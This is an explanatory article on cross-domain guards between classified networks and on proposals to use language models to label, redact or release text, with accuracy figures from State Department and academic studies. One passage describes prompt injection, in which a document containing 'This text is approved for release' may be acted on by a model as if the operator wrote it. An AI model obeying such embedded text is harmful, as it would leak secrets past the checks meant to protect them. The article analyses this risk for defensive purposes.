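# Language models as content inspection and redaction engines in cross-domain guards

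## Cross-domain guards and how information is released through them

A cross-domain guard is a device between computer networks of different classification levels. It inspects each item sent between them and passes, changes or blocks it under set rules. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need guards because they keep separate networks for different levels of secrecy but still have to move orders, reports and warnings between them. The main worry is movement from a more secret network to a less secret one, since nobody can recall a secret once the wrong people have read it. Language models can now read and rewrite ordinary prose, and some proposals would have them judge what classification a text requires, redact it, or advise on whether to release it. A model would join a chain of mechanical checks whose basic form dates from the late 1970s.

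### Domains, solutions and guards

A security domain is a network or system run under one security policy and one highest classification. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon introduction to the subject, lists American examples, which are NIPRNet (unclassified), SIPRNet (Secret), JWICS (Top Secret) and the CENTRIXS networks, which carry Secret information that particular coalitions may see. Even the data bus inside a military vehicle can count as a domain. A domain is identified by its full marking, which is a classification level plus any limits on who may receive the information.

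When two domains are connected, the more highly classified one is usually the high side and the other is the low side. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) adds that a caveat can also determine which side is high, so a Secret network for one nation's eyes only is the high side when connected to a Secret network shared with allies.

A cross-domain solution is an approved system that gives access to security domains or moves data between them. An access solution lets one person work in several domains from one desk. Keystrokes and mouse movements travel down to the less classified system and screen images travel back up, but no files cross. Adam reports that more access solutions are in service than any other type. A transfer solution moves data between domains, in one direction or both. Adam also lists a multilevel type, a single store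 that holds labelled data of several classifications. The Australian Signals Directorate knew of no authorised multilevel system in Australia when it last revised its guidance, in 2021.

Guards are transfer-type cross-domain solutions, and each inspection step inside a guard is a filter. A guard resembles a firewall only loosely. According to Adam, a firewall connects domains at the same level and blocks selected traffic that would normally pass, whereas a cross-domain solution connects domains at different levels and allows selected traffic that would normally be blocked. A cross-domain solution also examines the content of a message, while a firewall mostly examines the packets that carry it.

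A guard has to account for the people and programs on the high side. A sender may be careless or disloyal. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes an outsider on the low side who gets malicious software up to the high side and uses it to send data back down.

### The path of one report

Suppose an analyst on a national Secret network has a ten-paragraph intelligence report. Nine paragraphs describe a militia's movements and how the government learned of them. Paragraph seven, which is marked as releasable to the coalition, warns that the militia has mined a bridge. To warn the coalition's drivers, the analyst has to get paragraph seven to the coalition network, which is the low side here.

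The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists most of the steps for releasing information through a guard in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which American agencies select security requirements for their systems. Each site chooses its own combination and order of steps. A typical sequence follows.

The analyst first submits the whole report. The guard blocks everything except what its rules expressly allow. It confirms that the sender and recipient may use the connection, then checks the label. In NIST's example rule, a destination labelled Secret may receive items labelled Secret but not items labelled Top Secret. The analyst's report as a whole is marked for national eyes only, which excludes the coalition network, so the guard blocks the transfer.

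A label check can be very simple. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes a guard that passed electronic mail between a Secret network and an unclassified one. Its label filter searched the body of each message for a line stating the classification, which the message's author had to include. Such a filter can detect the classification the author claimed but cannot verify that it is correct.

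The analyst makes a redacted copy that contains only paragraph seven, labels it releasable to the coalition and submits it. Some guards can do the redaction themselves. NIST provides for a guard that breaks an item into parts and masks or removes those that may not be released. This works as long as each part has a reliable marking.

The copy passes the label check and reaches the format check, where the guard confirms that the file is of a permitted type. NIST warns against relying on the file's name for this; the content itself has to match the specification. The guard then takes the file apart, discards every element that does not belong, and writes a new file from what is left. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this content disarm and reconstruction, and has guards unpack embedded files and treat each one separately. This step is important for the analyst's copy because a word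 processor may have kept the nine deleted paragraphs in the file as tracked changes, and a rebuild that carries over only the visible text removes them.

NIST rates this kind of conversion among the most effective defences against malicious files and large classes of data theft. But a rebuild is designed to change a document's binary form while keeping its meaning, so a secret stated in an ordinary sentence comes through intact.

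Next the guard searches the text for words on a list that administrators draw up for their own site. The list might include codewords, the names of secret programmes and markings such as "Top Secret". Engineers call it a dirty-word list, and an earlier wording of the NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Security Policy Filters*, uses the term "dirty/clean word filters". When a filter finds a match, the site's policy determines whether the guard blocks the item, quarantines it, or removes or alters the word. Paragraph seven contains no listed word, so it continues through the guard.

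A person may now have to read the material. NIST expects filters wherever an automatic decision is possible and allows human review to replace or supplement them where it is not, which is often the case for free prose. The Australian Signals Directorate says the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to vouch for the release. It also cautions that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help and get worse as the material grows longer or arrives more often. In the running example, the reviewer reads one short paragraph and approves it.

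The approved file then crosses a one-way link, often a data diode, which is hardware that lets signals travel in only one direction. If traffic must flow both ways, the Australian guidance calls for two physically separate paths with their own filters, so that nobody on the low side can send anything back up the downward path. A diode on that path does not control which documents go down it. If a filter crashes, the guard should stop the transfer. The guard also logs what each filter did to each message, so an investigator can later reconstruct why the guard changed or refused an item.

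The filters looked for signs that an authorized person had decided to release the warning about the bridge to the coalition, but nothing on this path determined whether it was in fact fit for release. Smith made it a design rule that a site should choose its filters so that release depends, as far as possible, on the "witting act of an authorized individual" and not on the accidental or corrupted contents of a message. A digital signature is stronger evidence of such an act than a typed label, and he recommended signatures for large networks where the guard's owners have less control over the machines that produce the mail.

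### Classifying, downgrading, redacting and releasing

The terminology of guards does not clearly distinguish several different acts. Smith, for instance, says his guard reclassifies the mail it passes, although the label filter only passed a message if its author had already marked it unclassified. Four acts need to be distinguished here, because a proposal to let a language model "handle downgrades" could mean any of them.

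To classify information is to decide that it needs protection, and how much. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 distinguishes original from derivative classification. In original classification, an official with specific authority to do so decides for the first time that disclosing the information could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The level depends on the expected harm, with "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. In derivative classification, people copy, paraphrase or summarise that information in new documents and carry the existing classification forward, as the analyst who wrote the ten-paragraph report did. They don't need original classification authority, but they may not overrule the official who made the original decision.

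To do that consistently, the analyst needs a security classification guide, the document that records which facts about a programme are classified, at what level and for how long. A guide might list a radar's existence as unclassified and its range as Secret. The difficulty is in matching a sentence to an entry. For example, "The radar can see as far as the coast" contains no number, but a reader with a map can work out the range from it.

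Downgrading lowers the classification of information, for example from Top Secret to Secret, and declassifying removes the classification. Only an authorized official can do either. Neither changes the text, and the new status applies to the information wherever it appears.

Redaction, by contrast, removes or masks the parts of a document that may not be released, without changing the classification of the facts in them. The nine paragraphs that the analyst cut keep their original classification.

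Releasing an item means letting it pass to the low side. NIST permits this only if the receiving system provides the protections that the sending organisation specifies and the sender has a way to validate that the information is appropriate for release.

The running example therefore involved no downgrade. Someone had already marked paragraph seven as releasable, the analyst redacted the rest, and the reviewer and the guard together released the copy. If the original marking was wrong, flawless redaction and a flawless guard would not have stopped paragraph seven from reaching the coalition.

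### From the ACCAT Guard to the approved list

Guards grew out of the need for exceptions to the strictest rules for computer secrecy. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised military practice in a model under which a program may not read data above its own level or write data below it. The ban on writing down stops malicious code hidden in a program from copying Top Secret files into a Confidential folder, but it also keeps a document at the high level where it was created, even after its author has removed everything sensitive. Users needed a way to lower the label, so developers supplied privileged programs that bypassed the rule, as Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts. A guard puts such an exception in one place, where its owners can monitor it.

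The ACCAT Guard was among the earliest guards. The contractor Logicon built it with money from the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. Landwehr's 1981 survey for the Naval Research Laboratory, *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, dates the start of the work to the late 1970s. The guard linked two databases or networks at different security levels. Human operators monitored requests from the low database and sanitised the answers before they were sent back, so the operators made the judgements about content.

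Later guards were designed to need fewer people. In the Army's FORSCOM Guard, one operator screened the traffic of several terminals with help from programs that held a good deal of information about what users were likely to be doing. Landwehr reported that it ran well enough for the Army to test, though it drew some complaints from users. Two more guards, planned for space shuttle work at NASA and for an air intelligence system in Korea, were to run without an operator. Their designers meant to exploit the regularity of the traffic. An editing command, for example, produces a stereotyped response, while a database query might return something significant. Automating review by limiting what the machine has to handle doesn't help much with a paragraph of prose.

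The same survey gives an early example of why relying on human confirmation instead is risky. SIGMA, a message system used in a military experiment of the 1970s, required users to confirm any operation that might cause an insecure flow of information. Most of them confirmed every request without thinking about what it implied.

Radiant Mercury, a US Navy system that Lockheed Martin developed, shows how far automation had come three decades after the ACCAT Guard. *Tactical Command System*, a Navy budget document for fiscal year 2013, describes it as an automated means to sanitise and downgrade formatted data, meaning messages whose fields follow a fixed pattern. It still needed "a reliable human reviewer" for nonstandard messages. A contract that Lockheed Martin (2009) announced covered support for 483 Radiant Mercury installations worldwide, and the company listed coalition partners among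 the users.

Lockheed Martin (2010) also reported that a new version had received approval for Top Secret and Secret use from the Unified Cross Domain Management Office, which then coordinated such systems for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That role now belongs to the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Adam, it had been operating since 2017, and a joint memorandum from the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the intelligence community formally established it in February 2019. A January 2022 White House memorandum set out its authority at the national level. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* reported that this memorandum also ordered agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions.

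NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* explains that the office maintains the security requirements for American guards, under a strategy called Raise the Bar, and oversees the testing programme. The office also keeps a list of approved products, called the baseline, and the Defense Department may deploy only products on it. Being listed doesn't by itself permit a connection. Adam describes a laboratory assessment, then a second assessment at the site where the guard will run, then a decision by the officials responsible for the networks involved, with re-accreditation every year. If a guard is changed, it goes back to the laboratory. Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and Adam advises agencies to buy or modify an existing product where they can.

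Governments differ in which connections they treat as cross-domain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applies its cross-domain guidelines to gateways between security domains when at least one is classified SECRET or TOP SECRET.

### Where word lists fall short

A word list matches strings of characters, but classification depends on what a text means and what its readers could infer from it. A word list can therefore flag unclassified text and miss classified text.

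Suppose the site's list includes HERON, the codename of the aircraft that found the mines. The filter will stop a paragraph that names the aircraft, but also a harmless note about herons at the river. And it will pass this sentence: "Seen from the air at 04:10, through heavy cloud." No word in it is secret, but an informed reader can infer that the aircraft carries a radar that can detect mines in bad weather, and the time may show whose flight it was. Administrators could add "cloud" and "air" to the list, but the filter would then block most weather reports.

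Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for classification. A list of prohibited strings cannot capture such an association, because no single string reveals it. NIST makes a broader point when it defines unstructured data, which includes text in ordinary written language, as data whose form does not lend itself to rules about the classification of what it conveys.

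A deliberate leaker can defeat a word list even more easily, by misspelling the codeword or hiding data inside a picture. The Australian Signals Directorate states that dirty-word filtering alone will not stop malicious attempts to take data out. It also doubts that any guard handling complex file types can eliminate the risk, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide data among valid data; a guard can only reduce how much gets through. A filter that could interpret English might catch the sentence about the cloud, but it would have no special advantage against a message encoded in the spacing between words.

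That part is still large, which explains the interest in language models. An operator can give a model a paragraph and the relevant entries of a classification guide, and the model will return a judgement about what the paragraph conveys. Unlike a filter, a language model takes in the operator's instruction and the paragraph as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes each next token from everything before it. Developers insert markers to show where the instruction stops and the document starts, and they train models to give the operator's words priority, but that priority is a learned tendency, not an enforced separation. If a document contains the sentence "This text is approved for release", a word-list filter only compares its characters with the list, while a model may act on it as if the operator had written it. Attackers exploit this weakness in prompt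 injection.

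## What language models are proposed to do at the boundary

A language model's control over a release depends on how its output is used. In existing proposals, the model either suggests a label to a person, redacts or rewrites text, releases an item without human approval, or writes the rules that an ordinary filter then runs.

### The four roles

In the labelling role, the model receives a document and the relevant entries of the security classification guide. It suggests a marking for each paragraph, perhaps with a reason or a confidence score. The author or a reviewer then accepts or changes each marking, so a wrong suggestion can lead to a release only if that person accepts it. For the sentence "Seen from the air at 04:10, through heavy cloud", a useful model would suggest Secret and cite the guide's entry on the aircraft's sensors.

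In the redacting role, the model takes a document and a description of what the intended readers may see, and produces a new version of the document. It may just delete or mask passages, leaving only the author's words, or it may rewrite them, so that the sentence about the cloud becomes "Seen early this morning". A reviewer then considers the new version for release. If the text has been rewritten, the reviewer must also check it against the original, because the model may have changed the warning while removing the secret.

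In the releasing role, the model reads the same material as in the labelling role, but its output is a decision that the guard carries out. Nobody reads the item first, so a single wrong answer can put a secret on the low side, though an investigator may find the mistake in the log afterwards.

In the rule-writing role, the model drafts word lists, patterns or format rules from the classification guide and perhaps some sample documents, both supplied by engineers. It does not process the traffic. Administrators test the draft and install the parts they accept, and an ordinary filter applies those to each item. For the report on the mined bridge, a model might draft a rule to hold any paragraph containing both a time of day and the phrase "from the air". The filter would treat the same paragraph the same way every time, and an evaluator could read the rule. But the rule only matches strings,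 so it would miss "our pilot spotted them before dawn" and would stop some harmless airfield notices.

A model in any of the other three roles has to run on the high side, because it reads text that nobody has yet cleared to leave that side.

### Proposals from before language models

Defence researchers were trying to automate security classification well before language models could do it. In *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, Brown and Charlebois (2010) of Canada's defence research agency reported over 80 per cent accuracy in automatically classifying documents by sensitivity.

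In *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015) observed that most data in a defence network has no label, which leaves a guard with nothing to check. People found labelling slow, and unlabelled material was accumulating every year. The researchers analysed how well machine learning could classify documents by topic, and proposed using the result to help the person who assigns the label.

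Several of the same researchers also did early work related to the rule-writing role. In *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification*, Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues (2015) compared a guard to a spam filter and looked for better word lists. A program can derive such a list from examples of classified and unclassified text, so administrators don't have to think of every word themselves, but the list is only as trustworthy as the examples.

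NATO began with fixed policies instead of learned judgements. *Formal Modelling of Content-Based Protection and Release for Access Control* (Armando, Oudkerk and colleagues, 2013) described a NATO sharing system and demonstrated it with a missile-defence program that simulates the consequences of intercepting an attack. The program annotates maps with its findings, and an access-control module then tailors each user's view of the map to their clearance and terminal. Redacting by fixed rules suits such a map because a program has produced the annotations in a known form, but it is much harder to do with a paragraph that an analyst typed.

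NATO planned to have staff review prose documents at its Information Clearing House, a single checkpoint between security domains, before the documents crossed. In *Devil in the details* (2017), Richter and Wrona, two researchers at NATO's communications agency, argued that manual review would become a bottleneck. They proposed that a program label each document and attach a confidence level to the label before staff reviewed it.

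To test this, Richter and Wrona trained four kinds of standard classifier on declassified NATO documents, drawn from an archive of more than 30,000. The best one, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave close to 80 per cent of the test documents their original marking. An earlier NATO trial with a commercial product did about as well. Richter and Wrona also scored the direction of the errors, because marking a document too low can cause a leak, while marking it too high is mostly an inconvenience. Their documents were all Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, so they did not test whether the classifiers could tell classified documents from unclassified ones, which is the distinction that matters most on a link to an unclassified network.

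Richter and Wrona ruled out replacing the reviewers because the classifiers were not accurate enough and because of NATO's accreditation requirements. But under their plan, reviewers would concentrate on low-confidence documents and check the others only as far as audit and security control required. If operators set the confidence threshold so that 95 per cent of the labels above it were correct, a figure Richter and Wrona used as an illustration, about 50 of every 1,000 documents above it would still be mislabelled, some with labels that were too low. If reviewers only glance at these documents, a classifier in the labelling role comes close to taking on the releasing role, though no one decided that it should. *Deep learning NATO document labels* (2018) applied neural networks to the same task.

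In a 2018 request for information, the Pentagon asked industry about a tool that would help determine how highly to classify a document. According to NextGov's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions*, the tool would also automatically redact a document whenever someone shared it with readers who were allowed to see only part of it. Defense One (2018) added that the Pentagon wanted the tool to be "primarily automated", to serve up to 25,000 users at once and to keep an audit trail. Privileged users could override it, which is a much weaker check than requiring their approval. If nobody stepped in, the redacted copy would reach the less-cleared reader, so the tool would in effect both redact and release documents. The request did not commit the government to buying anything.

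Five years later the Air Force hired a company to build a narrower tool. The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023) describes a system that sorts complex documents and tags them with classification markings, following policies the customer can adjust.

### The ACME pilot

The current American effort is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo on 5 October 2026 that gives the department six months to start a small-scale deployment of automated security classification. The memo describes ACME as a suite of AI-aided tools that the Air Force created. The Air Force's top civilian official is the executive agent for the pilot.

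Feinberg complains that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications, which burden security systems, keep networks from working together and trap data in separate stores. He also blames them for the slow release of information and a loss of public trust.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for every original classification decision in the department. This could mean that ACME will record officials' decisions, in effect replacing many separate classification guides with one searchable guide, or that it will make some of the decisions designated officials have historically made themselves. The difference matters because an error in an original decision, unlike an error in a single document's label, passes into every document that people later derive from it.

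The Air Force had asked industry about ACME five weeks before the memo. It posted the request for information on 28 August, with answers due a week later, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. The Air Force wanted an automated or AI-assisted capability to support Joint All Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. ACME was to manage the whole life cycle of classification under Executive Order 13526, including declassification.

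DefenseScoop reports that in the same notice, officials called the existing process "manual, human-intensive" and incompatible with the volume and speed of modern information. They blamed outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification on the antiquated software used by the hundreds of officials with authority to make original classification decisions. They estimated the department's backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages.

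It is hard to tell from outside how much of ACME exists. In August the Air Force was still looking for vendors, including companies from outside the defence industry, who could show that their technology was mature, but in October Feinberg described tools that the Air Force had already made. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use, so it is unclear whether ACME relies on a language model for its judgements. By 24 November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

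The public accounts describe ACME as classification management, not as a guard or a component on a transfer path between networks. Its labels would still matter because guards act on labels.

A guard that NATO wants to buy depends directly on the label a person gives each item. NCI Agency's *Market Survey* (2024) asked companies what they could supply for the Information Clearing House and its release gateway. In the process it describes, the author labels the item, a disclosure officer checks it against the mission commander's release policies, and a release authority carries out the final release. The guard between the secret and unclassified mission networks then approves or rejects the item based on its classification label, which is cryptographically bound to the content. The survey does not mention AI.

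Cryptographic binding can show that neither the label nor the content has changed since they were bound, but like a simpler label check, it cannot show that the label was correct. A Secret paragraph that ACME had wrongly marked unclassified could therefore still pass.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI and defence at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the memo was right about over-classification and isolated data. He thought automation could help with material that people over-classify, under-classify or mislabel. He also suspected that the vast majority of the information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying.

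Wallin worried that an AI system could misclassify sensitive material faster than people do, and that someone might share it before anyone caught the error. Faster sharing would also put more information on the networks of allies and partners, which he thought might have weaker cybersecurity than American systems. An adversary can also piece together a secret from several declassified fragments, and an automated system might release those fragments more quickly. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed to be.

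His point about the harmless majority is a good reason to automate some classification work, but we can learn little from it about the risk at a guard. A system could label nearly everything correctly because nearly everything is harmless, and still fail on the few paragraphs the guard exists to catch.

### One model, or one for each exemption

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) has worked for the Pentagon on the related problem of how to review old records for declassification. Reviewers look for exemptions, the reasons a declassification guide lists for keeping a passage secret. In slides from June 2024, ARLIS compared two ways for software to help reviewers.

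One way is to have a single model, such as a large language model, read the text and predict which exemptions apply. ARLIS called this a black box. Users cannot see why the model gave an answer or what the answer is based on, and if the model proves wrong, they have to replace all of it.

ARLIS preferred to build a separate, explainable model for each exemption. One model might combine a keyword list with a program that recognises country names, while another might combine keywords, a program that recognises rates, and a measure of whether the passage is about acquisition. In a demonstration with unclassified Vietnam War material, the search for one exemption highlighted mentions of Agent Orange or napalm, and another highlighted references to neutral countries. Reviewers could hover over a highlighted passage to see why the software had picked it out. If one model makes mistakes, developers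 can correct it without changing the others.

These models would be part of a longer sequence of checks. Software would first look for existing markings and classified keywords, then for information that belongs to other agencies, which requires models trained on those agencies' documents. It would also look for unmarked nuclear and intelligence information, with help from the Department of Energy and the CIA. ARLIS would automate the remaining exemptions that depend on single keywords. Other exemptions would always require a person, with the software only gathering the surrounding context.

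The slides contrast this with a State Department model that gives each diplomatic cable a score. Above 0.9 the model predicts that the cable is exempt, below 0.1 that it can be declassified, and anything in between goes to further review. ARLIS suggested adding its own models to explain the doubtful cases by naming an exemption and highlighting a phrase, so that reviewers know what to look for.

The explainable design, built from keywords and entity recognition, might search for sensor names and distances, but it would miss the sentence about the cloud, much as a word list does. A language model given the guide might catch that sentence, but this ability is also the hardest to explain. ARLIS left room for a compromise in which a language model handles a particular exemption when it is the right tool. ARLIS did not propose removing the reviewer under either design, and its slides say that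 declassification "must remain" centred on people.

### The case for automation

The first argument for automation is the amount of material. ARLIS warned of a "digital tsunami" of electronic classified records, which declassification offices will have to review with the same resources as before. The Pentagon's paper backlog alone is 140 million pages, which would take one reviewer more than 1,200 years at 500 pages a day and 220 working days a year.

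Delay matters more than backlog at a guard because the material is new and someone is waiting for it. Holding an item protects the secret but can endanger the people who need the information. If a reviewer takes six hours to reach a paragraph about a mined bridge, coalition drivers spend six more hours on the road without the warning.

Over-classification adds to the delay, because somebody has to review every paragraph that an author marks Secret out of caution before it can move to a lower domain. Many authors have reason to be cautious, since they may be investigated for marking a paragraph too low but usually face no consequences for marking it too high. A model that suggested the lowest defensible marking while the author was still writing could prevent some of this review work. It could not fix a classification guide that is too strict, and would apply such a guide to more documents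 than people could. Officials have to fix the guide by changing the policy, as they did for American space programmes. *How DOD's Overhaul of Space Classification Will Help Operations, Industry, Allies* (Harpley, 2024) describes that rewrite as a possible aid to cooperation with other countries.

Coalitions feel these problems most. The NCI Agency says existing systems do not meet NATO's needs for exchanging military information. Most of the alliance's operations require working extensively with outsiders such as the United Nations, the European Union and non-governmental organisations, and the new gateway is meant to reach partners like these through unclassified connections. Military AI programmes add to the demand. GovConWire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force’s Push* describes how classification divides the large pools of data they need.

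Automation may also improve security, given how much word lists miss. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left Chat* (Davis, 2026) points out that commercial tools for preventing data leaks also rely mostly on keywords and fixed patterns. A model that read every outgoing paragraph could stop some secrets that an author mislabelled and a tired reviewer missed. An agency should therefore compare a model with its existing reviewers and filters, whose error rates may be high, rather than with a perfect reviewer.

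These arguments do not support all four roles equally. A second reader that can only raise an alarm would provide much of the security benefit. Most of the time goes into human reading, so if a reviewer still reads every document in full, a suggested label may catch errors but will save little time. Large time savings require people to read less, which leaves fewer people in a position to notice the model's mistakes. Using the model to write rules avoids this trade-off, but only for text that fixed rules can handle, and much of the prose would still have to wait for a reviewer.

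### Language models in approved guards

A web search found no approved guard that its maker or a government publicly describes as having a language model on its release path. One could exist without public documentation, since details of a guard's filters may be sensitive.

Guard manufacturers advertise to buyers of AI, but they mostly offer the guard as a way to supply data to an AI system or protect it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* promotes filtering under set policies to keep poisoned data out of AI systems and to stop leaks. Everfox's *Unleashing AI* presents cross-domain solutions as a way to bring data from several classification levels to an AI system. In both cases the model uses the guard's output but plays no part in determining what the guard releases.

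## How accurately models judge whether text is classified

When a model reviews text for a guard, its miss rate is the share of sensitive items that it wrongly marks as releasable, and its false-hold rate is the share of releasable items that it wrongly holds. Researchers usually report recall, the share of sensitive items that the model catches, instead of the miss rate; 90 per cent recall means a 10 per cent miss rate. They also report precision, the share of the model's holds that were correct.

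Agencies more often publish a single figure for accuracy or agreement, meaning the share of all items on which the model's answer matched a human reviewer's. A model that misses every classified item can still score very well. When the US State Department reviewed its diplomatic cables from 1998, it found that about 98 per cent no longer needed protection. A program that declassified every cable unread would have matched the department's review on about 98 per cent of them, but its miss rate would have been 100 per cent.

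### The State Department's cable review

American agencies must review classified records of permanent historical value before the records turn 25 years old, when they would otherwise be declassified automatically. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the State Department's review programme, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that his staff review over 100,000 cables a year and will face more than 650,000 a year by 2030. The department therefore built the scoring model that ARLIS later offered to supplement with explanations.

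The model is an ordinary classifier, which sorts documents into categories and writes no text. Data scientists trained it on reviewers' decisions about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it against reviewers' decisions on 78,023 cables from 1997. A high score means a cable resembles those reviewers had exempted from declassification. In the test, the threshold was 0.90 for exempting a cable and 0.01 for declassifying one, and scores in between counted as "unsure".

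The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a set of slides for a public advisory committee, gives the results:

| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers had decided the same | Reviewers had decided the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Exempt | 883 | 719 | 164 |
| Unsure | 28,433 | – | – |

The slides report an accuracy of 98.97 per cent on the 49,590 cables that the model decided. They also report that declassifying all 78,023 cables would have been 96.53 per cent accurate, because reviewers had exempted only 3.47 per cent of them, or about 2,700. The model declassified 346 of these exempt cables, so its miss rate would be about 13 per cent even if people correctly judged every cable it left undecided. It declassified nearly a third of the 1,065 exempt cables that it decided without help.

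The model was still useful. If the department had declassified 48,707 randomly chosen cables, about 1,700 would have been ones that reviewers wanted to exempt, roughly five times as many as the model let through.

Officials have cited several percentages for this work that measure different things. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* quotes Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, a department data scientist, telling the advisory committee there was "around 96% agreement with human reviewers" on the 1997 cables. In the slides for that meeting, 96.53 per cent appears only as the score for declassifying everything, so her figure may describe that baseline rather than the model.

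The department's annual report on freedom of information, which the slides reproduce, gives agreement as 97 to 99 per cent. That range fits the model's confident decisions, which exclude the 36 per cent of cables it passed to people. In October 2023 Eric Stein, a senior official, said that the model was 97 per cent as accurate as humans. Federal News Network reported him as saying that some of the other 3 per cent were problems with the data, not review decisions. But the department had only compared the model's decisions with human ones, which cannot show how accurate the humans were. Charlston's figure, 99.29 per cent, is the share of the model's declassifications that matched the reviewers' decisions and, like the other figures, is not a miss rate.

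The department then used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998, according to *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024). On its first pass, the model declassified 60 per cent, exempted 1 per cent and gave an uncertain result for 39 per cent. Reviewers checked all 1,427 exemptions and agreed with 86.9 per cent. They checked 1,587 of the declassifications and agreed with 99.9 per cent. After the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' answers, it gave an uncertain result for only 8 per cent of the cables.

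In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of 2,037 declassifications but only 58.1 per cent of 405 exemptions, where the team had expected 85 per cent. Stehle and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance rather than to the model. They report that going over the policy again with the reviewers resolved the problem.

The figure of 99.5 per cent means that reviewers objected to about ten of the 2,037 declassifications. The department accepted the model's decision to declassify roughly 97,000 cables, and if the sample was typical, reviewers would have exempted about 490 of them. The department exempted some 2,400 cables that year, so despite this high figure, the model may have missed about one in six of the cables that needed protection. This estimate is rough, since it depends on ten cables and on reviewers who may have been misreading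 their guidance at the time.

According to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. People still checked samples, decided the cases where the model was unsure and watched for new topics it had not learned. By the end, people had decided about 20 per cent of the cables, which is more than the unsure cases and the checks combined. The department put the saving in reviewers' time at over 80 per cent.

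A guard's task is harder than reviewing old cables. Cables have a consistent format, and the department had years of its own decisions on similar cables to learn from. Even so, other agencies' secrets confused the model, according to Charlston. The cables from 1997 also weren't written to deceive a classifier, as text sent through a guard may be. Mistakes do less harm after 25 years, too. When someone at the 2023 meeting asked about records released in error, Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" That is a fair answer for an archive, where caution makes the public wait longer for its history. A guard protects current secrets, so its owner can accept fewer errors.

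### Experiments on leaked and declassified documents

Academic researchers cannot normally publish tests on current secrets, so they use leaked or declassified documents and ask a model to recover the original marking. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) reported an early large experiment in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*. They combined seven standard classifiers and trained them on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, using both the text and details such as the sender and subject keywords. The classifiers caught 90 per cent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 per cent of the others.

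More recent experiments use language models such as BERT and DeBERTa, which read a whole passage in context and output a category instead of writing text.

Such a test is too easy if the answer is still in the document. American officials often begin each paragraph with a code such as "(S)" for Secret, and a model that learns to spot the code can score well without learning anything about secrets, a problem called label leakage. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues tried to measure its effect in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (August 2026), using diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99.0 per cent accurate on the raw cables. After they removed the paragraph codes, sentences that stated the classification, and standard distribution notices, the same method was 86.26 per cent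 accurate on a set of 16,000 cables. The two sets may also contain different mixes of cables, so leakage might not explain the whole drop.

Leakage matters for a guard because an ordinary label check can already find a paragraph marked "(S)". A model would be most useful on paragraphs that were left unmarked or marked too low by mistake, and a test with the codes left in cannot measure its accuracy on those paragraphs.

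BERT was the most accurate of the six methods that Zainab and colleagues tried on the cleaned cables, at 89.14 per cent. It caught 86.66 per cent of the sensitive cables and missed about 13 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 84 to 89 per cent across the six methods, but recall ranged only from 86.4 to 87.2 per cent. The more accurate methods gained mostly by making fewer false holds, and they missed about as many sensitive cables as the less accurate ones.

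*SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large* (Sariçiçek and Dener, 2026) reports much higher scores and names cross-domain solutions as a use for its model. The model combines three training runs of a modified DeBERTa and reached 96.12 per cent accuracy on leaked cables with three levels of marking. Of 66 Secret cables in the test, it marked 15 as Confidential and none as Unclassified. A guard between a Secret network and an unclassified one would have held those 15 cables, but a guard between a Secret network and a Confidential one would have let them through.

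There are reasons to be careful with the 96 per cent figure. On a second set of documents, one training run was 23 percentage points less accurate than another that differed only in its random starting point. The combined model also scored far better on the final test than the separate runs had scored in validation, the trial that researchers use to choose settings. Such a gap can arise when the training data includes test documents, although the paper describes a fixed and separate test set. The researchers also examined which words had influenced the model and found that the placeholder that replaced the markings still gave it a small clue.

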